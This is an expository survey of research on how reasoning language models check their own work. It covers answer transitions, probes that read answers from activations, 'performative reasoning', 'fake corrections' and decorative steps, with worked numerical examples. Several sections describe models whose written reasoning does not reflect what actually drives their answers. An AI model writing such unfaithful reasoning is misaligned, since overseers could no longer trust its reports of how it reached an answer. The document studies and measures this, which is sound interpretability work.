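Reflection removed two thirds of the errors on MATH-500 and almost none on AIME 2024. Models reflect more on easier problems, which Kang and colleagues find counterintuitive, but for this model reflection also removed the largest share of errors on the easiest set.

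The MATH-500 figure may be too high. Human reviewers accepted 94% of 426 extracted candidates, so the extractor probably misread some first answers. If it then read a later answer correctly, the model would appear to have corrected itself. In another of the paper's experiments, Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect the first candidate and stopped Qwen3-8B there. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, so by this measure the rest of the trace had removed 3.0 of 5.6 points of error, still more than half. Over all five sets, stopping at the first candidate lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and token use by 29.9%.

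### Intermediate results and second solutions

Comparing candidate answers misses any checking that happens before the first one. A model that catches a slip in its third line and then reaches the right answer is counted as correct on its first try.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* examines these earlier checks, using GPT-5 to label every step in traces from four models on four sets of mathematics problems. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of the total, and for every model their share was highest on MATH-500. In Qwen3-8B's traces, about 40% to 58% of the reflective steps rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others changed strategy. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks found no error. That figure doesn't separate rechecks that confirmed a correct result from those that missed an error, because GPT-5 recorded only whether a recheck exposed an error, not whether one existed.

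The researchers also built a system that interrupts some rechecks. It stores past rechecks, and when similar ones have found nothing, it inserts a short instruction to move on. This saved up to 20.3% of tokens at about the same accuracy. Many rechecks are therefore predictably unnecessary, but the result doesn't show that the less predictable ones are, because the system lets them proceed.

Models also write whole alternative solutions after finishing a first one. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* (short for "forest of errors"), argue that these later solutions do more harm than good. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, they report that 15.5% of cases went from right to wrong, 79.1% stayed wrong and 5.4% went from wrong to right. These figures add up to 100% but leave out every case that stayed right, so the 15.5% is not the share of initially right solutions that became wrong. If 100 cases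 stayed right for every 100 in the table, that share would be 15.5 out of 115.5, or about 13%, and with 400 it would be under 4%.

Later solutions repaired about 6% of wrong first solutions (5.4 out of 84.5). Across the five models and two benchmarks in the table, this share ranges from 1% to 8%. The two papers report conflicting results for this model. In the table from Jiang and colleagues, losses outnumber repairs by almost three to one, whereas Kang and colleagues found a gain of 2.9 points for the same model on the same problems. One paper compares whole solutions and the other compares candidate answers, which may explain some of the difference but probably not all of it.

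Jiang and colleagues also inserted messages into Qwen3-8B's reasoning that pointed out an error from early in the trace. While the model was still on its first solution, it corrected the error in 67.1% of cases and made what they call a fake correction in 32.4%, editing the wording but continuing with the same faulty logic. During later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%. A fake correction is performed verification of the second kind, since the verdict has no effect on what follows. One weakness of the comparison is that the error was much further back in the text during later solutions, which alone could make it harder to repair.

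### A worked set of 100 checks

A check can be real even if it almost never changes the answer, as a made-up example of 100 checks shows.

| Transition | What happened | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| T→T | A right answer was kept | 79 |
| T→F | A right answer was replaced by a wrong one | 1 |
| F→F, same | A wrong answer was kept | 14 |
| F→F, different | A wrong answer was replaced by another wrong one | 2 |
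| F→T | A wrong answer was corrected | 4 |

The model kept its answer in 93 of the 100 checks (79 right answers and 14 wrong ones), so a study would report 93% confirmations and 4% corrections. The model abandoned 6 of the 20 wrong answers, a catch rate of 30%, and 1 of the 80 right answers, a false-alarm rate of 1.25%. The verdicts therefore depend on whether the answer was right, even though the check misses most errors.

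A model that abandoned 7% of its answers at random, right and wrong alike, would also confirm 93%. A perfect checker would confirm 98% of first answers if 98% of them were right. The share of answers confirmed mostly reflects how good the first answers were.

The catch rate calculated from transitions between answers could be too low, because a model might reject a result, redo the work and arrive at the same result again. This would count as a confirmation.

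Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, give a formula that connects these transitions to accuracy:

accuracy after = accuracy before × share of right answers kept + (1 − accuracy before) × share of wrong answers corrected.

For the invented set, this is 0.80 × 79/80 + 0.20 × 4/20 = 0.83, a gain of three points. The formula also explains how a model that keeps most of its right answers can still lose accuracy by checking. Yang and colleagues asked ordinary chat models each question a second time. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers and corrected 23.9% of its wrong ones, yet its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because there were few wrong answers to correct. With the same two rates and a starting accuracy of 71%, it would have gained almost five points. *MatSciBench* (2025) reports the same pattern for questions in materials science. Self-correction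 by five models worsened 342 answers and improved 233, and it lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on easy questions but only 1.1 on hard ones.

A model can also change its answers more often without getting better at telling right from wrong. BoolQ, another of the tests that Yang and colleagues used, has yes-or-no questions, so a changed answer always switches between right and wrong, and the two shares give the catch rate and the false-alarm rate directly. When they repeated the question to Llama-3-8B, the catch rate was 29.8% and the false-alarm rate was 14.0%. A prompt that encouraged it to find errors raised the rates to 62.3% and 45.4%, but the gap between them grew only from 15.8 to 16.9 points. By the formula, this prompt would have lowered accuracy from 62.3% to about 57.5%, even though it would have corrected about twice as many wrong answers as repeating the question.

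Models often catch few of their own mistakes. In tests on medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that the odds of a model misjudging an answer were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. But a model's own mistakes are unusually hard for it to catch, since whatever led to the mistake may also affect the check. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and suggests that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper. If so, a model with a low catch rate may have carried out the check but lacked the knowledge to see the problem.

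### Why traces with a change of course are less accurate

Another way to judge reflection is to compare traces that contain it with traces that don't. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this with more than a million traces in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained three small models (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) by reinforcement learning and collected traces at many points during training. The tasks were MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. They counted a trace as containing a shift if it had a phrase such as "wait" or "hold on" and GPT-4o judged that the model then materially revised its approach.

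Shifts appeared in 6.31% of the traces. Of the traces with a shift, 6.6% ended in a correct answer, compared with 29.0% of the others. However, about 70% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. The pooled figures therefore largely compare Rush Hour with two tasks the model could solve.

The same problem arises within a single task, because models tend to change course on problems they find difficult. Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces on easy problems and 1,000 on hard ones. It changes course in 20 of the easy traces and 200 of the hard ones, which raises its chance of success from 90% to 95% on easy problems and from 10% to 15% on hard ones. Overall, the traces with a change of course would be right 22% of the time and the others 54%, so changing course would appear to reduce accuracy even though it improved accuracy on both easy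 and hard problems.

For the smallest model on MATH-500, traces with a shift were 18.35 percentage points less accurate than the others. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the gap shrank to 8.3 points. Even this smaller gap doesn't measure how much harm shifts do, because a model that has started badly on a problem has more reason to change course. On crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often than the others in the raw data (20.1% versus 9.6%), but shifts there were too rare to support a conclusion.

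The set-up also limits how far the results apply. Responses on MATH-500 could be at most 750 tokens long, so a model that started again might run out of room. The prompts invited reconsideration, and the crossword prompt told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" when a check failed. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1 and found only 5 shifts in 1,000 traces, but their procedure cuts each trace to 4,096 characters before labelling it, which could remove much of what a model like R1 writes.

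In a further experiment, they ran the model once, then again with an added sentence to trigger reconsideration, such as "Wait, something is not right, we need to reconsider". On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. This gain covers all 320,000 pairs of runs, although people sometimes quote it as the gain under high uncertainty. In a larger set of pairs, accuracy rose by 15.38 points in the most uncertain fifth, where the model's next-token probabilities were most spread out, and by 5.82 points in the rest. The uncertain runs also had lower accuracy to begin with (19.7% compared with 35.9%), so there was more room for correction.

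The second run turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. These were about 23% of the wrong answers and about 23% of the right ones. Accuracy rose because there were twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so the gain doesn't show that the model could tell which answers needed changing. The larger Qwen model gained 5.97 points, but the Llama model lost 4.19.

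A better comparison holds the problem fixed and measures how a reflection changes the chance of solving it. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) tracks this chance over successive rounds of reflection on AIME 2025. Some reflections raised it a lot, while others left it unchanged or lowered it. A small average effect, like those in *First Try Matters*, could come from a few very useful reflections among many that do nothing.

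### How a weak check can still help

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove that a check can be quite unreliable and still improve accuracy. In their model of reasoning, a problem takes n steps, and each new step is right with probability μ. Without checking, the chance of getting every step right is μⁿ. With checking, the model examines each step as soon as it has written it. If it rejects the step, it tries again, as often as necessary. The chance that an accepted step is right is then

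μ(1 − false-alarm rate) / [μ(1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − μ)(1 − catch rate)].

If the two rates are equal, they cancel out and the result is μ, so random rejection changes nothing. If the catch rate is higher, accepted steps are more reliable than unchecked ones. This is equivalent to the theorem's condition that checking helps exactly when the probability of rejecting a right step and the probability of accepting a wrong one add up to less than 1.

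The rates from the invented set show how a weak check can help. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without checking, it succeeds 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. With a catch rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 1.25%, each accepted step is right 92.7% of the time, and all ten are right about 47% of the time. The check misses 70% of errors but still raises the success rate by 12 percentage points, because small gains in accuracy at each step compound over ten steps.

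False alarms, by contrast, add extra attempts. A model whose checker caught every error but rejected half of the correct steps would always succeed eventually, but it would need about 22 attempts to complete the ten steps. With a token limit, it might never finish.

The theorem assumes that a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But real errors cluster on problems that are hard for the model, where a second attempt is also likely to fail. GPT-4 Turbo lost accuracy on GSM8K even though it kept most of its right answers and corrected some wrong ones. Yu and colleagues show that the condition becomes stricter when a rejection means that further attempts are less likely to succeed.

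Yu and colleagues tested the theory on very small transformers, with 1 to 16 million parameters, which learned to multiply and solve Sudoku puzzles while marking each of their own steps as right or wrong. Checking improved accuracy on hard problems for all but the smallest models, and it helped most when the models rarely rejected right steps. In multiplication, reinforcement learning then raised accuracy further, but the checks did not improve overall, because the models rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this shift to the limited number of attempts during training, which meant that a needless retry did more harm than a missed error.

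## Whether the model already holds its answer while it is still reasoning

Counts of candidate answers show when a model writes an answer down, but the model could have settled on that answer much earlier. Any exploration and checks it writes after settling may be performative reasoning, meaning text in which the model keeps deliberating after it is internally confident of its answer. To test for this, researchers either interrupt the model and make it answer immediately, or train a small classifier to predict its final answer from its activations. With both methods, they can often recover the answer at the start of the trace on easy recall questions, and much later on hard ones.

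### Two ways to get an answer from an unfinished trace

In forced answering, a researcher cuts off a trace partway through, inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and adds the opening of an answer, so that the next token should be the answer. For a multiple-choice question, the model's probabilities for the letters A to D then show which option it prefers and how strongly. Repeating this after every paragraph shows how the preference changes. Lanham and colleagues used an early version of this method on chat models.

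The second method leaves the trace unchanged. Researchers save the activations from many traces and train the classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer the model eventually gave, whether right or wrong. They then test the probe on new questions.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores each option using a learned weighted sum of the activations at one token. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried this on DeepSeek-R1 in *Reasoning Theater*. Averaged over positions in the trace, the probe predicted the final answer 31.85% of the time, compared with about 28% by chance. An attention probe, which uses every token up to the current position, reached 87.98%.

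In its basic form, an attention probe first gives each position a weight. If hₜ stands for the activations at position t, and q is a learned list of numbers, then

weight of position t = exp(q · hₜ) / sum of exp(q · hₛ) over all positions s so far.

The probe averages the activations using these weights and applies a linear probe to the average. Boppana and colleagues trained it on traces cut at random points, so that it would work at any stage of the reasoning.

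They attribute the difference to the model not keeping a copy of its answer at every token. Suppose its activations clearly indicate option B at the end of one sentence, and it then spends fifty tokens recalling a date. A linear probe on the date's last token may find nothing about B, while an attention probe can give most of its weight to the earlier token.

A more powerful probe might also compute some answers itself instead of finding the model's. As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. But any classifier trained on random labels should fail on new questions, however powerful it is, so this control doesn't rule out that possibility. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) provides better evidence, using a similar probe on Qwen3-8B. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted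 the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time. A probe that was solving the questions would have favoured the correct answers.

### Easy and hard multiple-choice questions

Boppana and colleagues compared two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. They also had Gemini-2.5-Flash read the unfinished traces and name the option the reasoning model seemed likely to choose, or reply "N/A" if the text gave no sign.

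On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the beginning of the trace, while the text reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues measured performativity by fitting a curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the trace and averaging the difference between its slope and that of the text reader's curve. If the probe's accuracy stayed level while the reader's rose steadily by 40 percentage points, performativity would be about 0.4.

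| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answering compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very large for R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS, whose figure on the hard questions is about half its figure on the easy ones. The measure compares only slopes, so a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the reader throughout would score 0. R1's 0.012 on the hard questions therefore means that the probe and reader improved at about the same pace, not that everything the probe could detect was in the text. The probe and forced answering were still somewhat ahead of the reader.

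The gap also depends on the reader. Its instructions were not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so a reader allowed to guess sooner might have narrowed the gap at the start of the trace. The probes were less accurate on GPQA-Diamond (67.77% for R1 and 50.74% for GPT-OSS), perhaps because Boppana and colleagues trained them only on MMLU-Redux. They may therefore have missed some early answers, but forced answering needs no training and shows the same pattern.

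How easy a question is depends on the model. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, whereas the probe for the full R1 was accurate almost from the start. The small model may have to work out facts that the large one can recall.

Models also reach the answer later when a problem requires calculation. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K's word problems, stopping their reasoning after each step. Of the problems the models eventually got right, they could answer fewer than 5% after the first step.

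### "New World Order" and the Python tuple

Boppana and colleagues illustrate the two patterns with two of R1's MMLU-Redux traces. In one, the question is what people meant by the term "New World Order". Before R1 begins reasoning, the probe already gives option B a probability of over 90%. R1 still writes that it needs to "recall" the term and goes through all four options three times, while the probe's probability for B stays the same. The researchers describe this as probably performative.

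The other question is what Python 3 prints for a line of code that reads the first item of a tuple, a fixed list of values. The code uses an older form of the print command, which works in Python 2 but causes an error in Python 3. The probe at first favours option B, the answer for Python 2, and its confidence rises to 90% as R1 considers each option. At step 38, R1's reasoning turns to the question's mention of Python 3 and the difference between the versions. Both the trace and the probe then switch to another answer.

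The Python trace gives reason for caution in interpreting the "New World Order" trace. At 90% confidence, the Python trace could have passed for performative reasoning, but the model still changed its answer. In the "New World Order" trace, the model might also have abandoned B on any pass over the options if it had found a reason to. The steady probe shows that it didn't, but this would be expected whether the model reviewed the options and found no problem or only appeared to review them.

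### Whether backtracking is a sign of real doubt

*Reasoning Theater* also states in its abstract that backtracking, sudden realizations and similar inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief. The abstract treats these inflection points as signs of genuine uncertainty, but the figures support a weaker conclusion.

Gemini-2.5-Flash labelled the inflections in each trace. Boppana and colleagues then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These were 215 of R1's 522 traces on MMLU-Redux and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514. The table gives the number of inflections per step.

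| Inflection | R1, always confident | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, always confident | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Inflections were about half as common in the confident traces, where the probe's reading never wavered, but they were far from absent. R1's overall rate was 0.038 inflections per step, which implies that its confident traces contained about 28% of all steps and about 15% of all inflections.

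The way the researchers sorted the traces also explains part of the difference. If an inflection changes the model's answer, confidence in the old answer has to fall, so the trace will usually end up in the second group. That group also includes traces in which confidence stayed at 85% throughout. Difficult questions could produce both lower confidence and more reconsideration, even if no particular "wait" corresponded to a particular doubt.

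If inflections in the written reasoning were directly linked to shifts in the probe's answer, the two should occur close together. Boppana and colleagues looked for inflections within ten steps of a probe shift, defined as a 20% change in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations followed 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift, but on GPQA-Diamond they were less common after a shift. Changing the window length or the size of the shift altered the results substantially. The researchers conclude that there is no consistent local pattern.

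The evidence therefore links inflections to uncertainty across whole traces, but it does not show that a single inflection reflects a change in the model's confidence at that point. It also provides little information about routine checks, because the labelling prompt covered only genuine changes of course. A step that reads "let me verify this" and then confirms the result might not have been counted.

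### What the two methods may be measuring

A probe can predict an answer simply because the model is about to write it, even if the model has not decided on it. To separate these possibilities, Han and colleagues trained the same kind of probe to predict both the option the model would name next and its final answer from the same token. They first tested Qwen3.5-4B on an artificial reasoning task, with its thinking mode off and a prompt asking for written reasoning. Just before the model first named a wrong option, the probes predicted that option 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, against a chance level of 18.6%.

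The result was the opposite for Qwen3-8B with thinking on and questions from MMLU, the set from which MMLU-Redux comes. The probe beat a baseline of always guessing the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points when predicting the final answer, but by only 23.0 when predicting the next option named. Even before the trace had mentioned any option by letter, the probe was 40.2 points above the baseline for the final answer. This supports the finding of early answers in *Reasoning Theater*, since the two studies used similar probes and questions. Han and colleagues could not determine which of the many differences between their two experiments reversed the result.

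A probe that correctly predicts the final answer partway through the reasoning doesn't show that the model would give that answer if it stopped at that point. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that, in arithmetic, probes could recover information about carried digits throughout the trace, but the model's preferred answer changed considerably along the way and usually became reliably correct only near the end.

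Forced answering measures that preference directly, but it can also create one. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the added text pushes the model to commit to an answer when it might have kept deliberating. The interruption may also impair small models. Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers from R1's distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters became less accurate in the second half of the trace, while the probe's accuracy did not fall. They suggest that the interrupted model may rely too much on whatever it is working on at that moment.

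Once the trace contains an explicit answer, a model forced to answer may just copy it. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that models given completed reasoning tend to take the answer from the text instead of following the steps again. Forced answering is therefore most informative before the first candidate answer appears.

### Probes for whether an answer is right

To check an answer it holds, a model also needs some information about whether the answer is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, looked for this information in QwQ-32B and five distilled R1 models. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "double-check", and used another model to extract the intermediate answer from each part and mark it right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict the mark from the reasoning model's activations at the part's last token.

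They measured success by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The scores were fairly well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 would be right. A probe for an ordinary chat model of the same size performed much worse, which suggests that training on long traces strengthens the signal.

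The signal transfers better to some kinds of problem than to others. A probe trained on GSM8K had an AUC of 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. These probes did not isolate a general internal signal of correctness, if one exists.

Zhang and colleagues could also predict whether an answer would be right before the model had finished writing it. Their predictions were 79% accurate at the end of each part, and accuracy was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through. These accuracies are hard to interpret because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, so always predicting "right" would do nearly as well.

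An early prediction of success may also partly reflect the question's difficulty. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reports an AUC of 0.84 for such predictions after four tokens of reasoning. When he separated easy from hard problems, the AUC fell to 0.77 and 0.72, so some of the original figure came from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. The relevant comparison for a check is between a right and a wrong result on the same problem.

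When Zhang and colleagues stopped the 8-billion-parameter model as soon as the probe's score reached 0.9, it kept its accuracy of 88.6% and used 19% fewer tokens. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 saved 24% of tokens, with 88.2% accuracy. They conclude that the model encodes whether its answers are right but doesn't make full use of this information. The saving shows that the model often continues when it could safely stop. Even so, its written checks may not use the information at all, because a probe can find a pattern in the activations that has no influence on later text.

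### Decisions and guesses made before the reasoning

To test for influence, researchers have to change the activations. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think* for a simpler decision, whether to call an external tool such as a search function. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two sets of requests. For every pairing of model and request set, a linear probe applied just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9. A single token was enough, probably because the probe always used the same position and only had to distinguish two outcomes, whereas R1's linear probe had to work anywhere in a trace.

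The probe became less accurate about 5% of the way into the trace and then recovered. Its prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time, but the decision may have changed in a substantial minority of cases.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered each model by adding a fixed direction to its activations or subtracting it from them. The direction was the average difference between activations before tool calls and activations before other responses. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and whether the direction was added or subtracted. Steering along an unrelated direction reversed none.

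The traces often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play the song. Under steering, it still notes that the tool only changes the volume, but this doesn't stop it from deciding to set the volume to 100.

This experiment doesn't show that the decision was final before the reasoning began. The researchers calculated the direction from activations before the first reasoning token, but they kept adding it while the model wrote its trace. The steering could therefore have influenced the reasoning, the final decision or both.

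Another way to study early commitment is to compare a model's immediate answer with its answer after full reasoning. Shen and Yao (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B and a larger Qwen model in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*. When the immediate answer was wrong, full reasoning led to the same wrong answer in 26% to 36% of cases on MMLU-Pro and DetectBench, a test of finding clues in text. On MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems, the share was about 60%. So the models changed most of their initial wrong answers on MMLU-Pro and DetectBench, but not on MuSR, and the new answers were not always right.

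A final answer that matches the model's first answer doesn't by itself show that the first answer influenced the reasoning. The same misreading of a story could produce both answers, and they are more likely to match by chance when a question has few options.

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, provide more direct evidence that a model's first guess influences its reasoning. They estimated the first guess by forcing 64 immediate answers to each question. On three of their test sets, traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of questions where these guesses differed more from the final answer. To test whether the guess caused the extra reflection, they trained a distilled R1 model on statements that gave either wrong or right answers to letter-counting questions. Compared with training on unrelated statements, training on wrong answers increased the average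 trace length from 355.5 to 454.9 tokens, and training on right answers reduced it from 600.8 to 412.1.

This suggests that some reflection responds to a real internal conflict between the model's immediate guess and the result of its reasoning. But such a conflict is a poor sign of error when the guess is usually wrong. On AIME 2024, R1's immediate guesses were right 3.3% of the time and its reasoned answers 76.7%, so nearly every correct solution would conflict with the guess. A check triggered by this conflict could therefore have a real internal cause and still do little to distinguish right results from wrong ones.

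### How a later check can matter after early confidence

For this reason, being able to stop early doesn't prove that the remaining checks have no effect on the answer. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 on MMLU-Redux when the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer. This saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Some of the 3% loss may come from the probe's mistakes, but some may come from errors that R1 would have corrected later.

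Scalena and colleagues make a stronger claim about late checks. They made the models answer after every sentence of their reasoning and found that confidence usually jumped in a single step, which they call the commitment boundary. In the traces they kept, the boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 and 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS-20B. Before the boundary, the models in many traces gave other answers with some confidence and then dropped them, which is good evidence of real exploration. After it, the models often expressed doubt and rechecked their work, but their forced answers hardly changed.

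However, the researchers could locate the boundary only once the trace was complete. If a late check had overturned the answer, the jump to the new answer would normally have become the boundary. The checks after the boundary are therefore mostly ones that confirmed the result, so their lack of effect is partly due to how the boundary was defined.

The text after the boundary could still change the model's answer. When Scalena and colleagues slightly changed 20% of the numbers in that text, GPT-OSS-20B kept its answer in 95% of AIME 2025 traces. With half the numbers changed, it kept its answer in 72%.

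Researchers could edit a trace to add a problem that a later check could catch. In the "New World Order" trace, they could insert a clear reason to reject B into the first pass over the options, let R1 continue, and see whether it responds to the objection in its later passes or approves B anyway.

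## Measuring how much each written step affects the answer

Forced answering shows how a model's preferred answer changes over a trace, but not what would have happened if one step had been different. To test this, researchers alter, delete or replace the step and see whether the answer changes. A step is load-bearing if its content affects the final answer, and decorative if it has almost no effect. By most of these measures, a large share of steps are decorative. This result is hard to interpret for checks, because even a genuine check has almost no effect on the answer when it confirms one that is already right.

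### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each step by how much it changes the model's confidence in its own final answer. They cut the trace off after the step, force an answer, and record the probability of the answer the model gave after its full trace. They do this four times, once for each combination of the step intact or altered and the earlier steps intact or altered. They alter the scored step by shifting its numbers up or down by 1, 2 or 3, or by deleting the step if it has no numbers. In the earlier steps, they change only the numbers.

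The necessity effect is the difference the step makes when the earlier steps are intact, and the sufficiency effect is the difference it makes when they are altered:

necessity effect = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency effect = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

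True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|).

The table applies the formula to two invented steps, a calculation and a check.

| Probability of the model's final answer | Calculation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps intact, step intact | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Earlier steps intact, step altered | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Earlier steps altered, step intact | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Earlier steps altered, step altered | 0.20 | 0.14 |
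| True-Thinking Score | ½ × (0.01 + 0.40) = 0.205 | ½ × (0.00 + 0.01) = 0.005 |

When the earlier steps contain wrong numbers, including the calculation triples the probability of the answer. Testing only whether each step is necessary would make the calculation look almost as unimportant as the check, because the model can get the calculation's result from the earlier steps when they are correct. The check makes almost no difference whether those steps are correct or wrong.

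In the current version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning its two effects add up to at most one percentage point. On MATH, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, were decorative. The share was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score of the eight models in this comparison. A few steps have most of the influence. For a distilled R1 model with 7 billion parameters on AIME problems, the average score was around 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the decorative steps by keyword, most were calculations, but some were checks.

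Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a model doesn't use a correct check. After they change numbers in the earlier steps, the check still contains the right result, but the model gives a wrong answer based on the altered numbers. In a second example, the model uses the check and recovers the right answer. The two checks are worded similarly, so labelling both "verification" would not distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues also extracted a steering direction that can make a model use steps it otherwise wouldn't.

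Low scores for individual steps don't show that a model could do without all of those steps at once, so Zhao and colleagues tested this. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from its traces, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. Later steps tend to score higher, so the traces without the low-scoring steps may still have included the sentences that state the answer. In that case, the model could have copied the answer instead of working it out from the remaining steps.

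A further experiment avoids this problem because the model has to write a new trace. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. They write that this shortened the model's reasoning by 66%, but in their table the average on MATH falls from 732 tokens to 488, a reduction of one third, so 66% appears to be the share that remained. Accuracy stayed at 88%. The model could evidently learn to solve these problems with less text, but this doesn't show that it hadn't used the removed steps in its original traces.

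### Resampling from each sentence

Changing a number in a trace can produce text that the model would never have written. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this by having the model write a replacement sentence and then finish the trace. They used a distilled R1 model with 14 billion parameters and chose ten MATH problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one trace with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, for a total of 20 traces averaging 144 sentences each.

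"Thought Anchors" compares two measures of a sentence's importance. For forced-answer importance, the researchers interrupt the model just before and just after the sentence, force 100 answers at each point, and measure how far the two sets differ. For counterfactual importance, they let the model continue to the end instead. They generate 100 continuations, or rollouts, that keep the sentence and 100 in which the model writes something else in its place. They then use a program that rates sentence similarity to discard replacements that mean much the same as the original.

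Both measures use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they move apart. For counterfactual importance,

importance = Σ P(a) × log[P(a) / Q(a)],

where the sum runs over all answers a, P(a) is the share of rollouts that reach answer a after a replacement sentence, and Q(a) is the share that reach it when the original sentence stays. Suppose replacing a sentence leads to two answers equally often, and keeping it leads to the first answer 90% of the time. The importance is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 with natural logarithms.

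Calculations had the highest forced-answer importance, but planning and uncertainty management, which includes backtracking, had higher counterfactual importance than calculations did. A model that has to answer immediately can use a number only if it has already obtained it, so the sentence that works out the number changes the forced answer. When the model can keep reasoning, and has already decided to multiply 17 by 24, it will usually do the multiplication even without a particular sentence, and most rollouts will reach the same result. A plan affects which calculations the model does, so it may have a large effect on the eventual answer even if it has no effect on an immediate one.

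One of the 20 traces shows this clearly. The task is to find how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, so the model first multiplies 5 by 4 and gets 20. But the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero does not count, so the right answer is 19. In sentence 12, the model writes that a leading zero might affect the count, and in sentence 13 it suggests converting the number to decimal instead.

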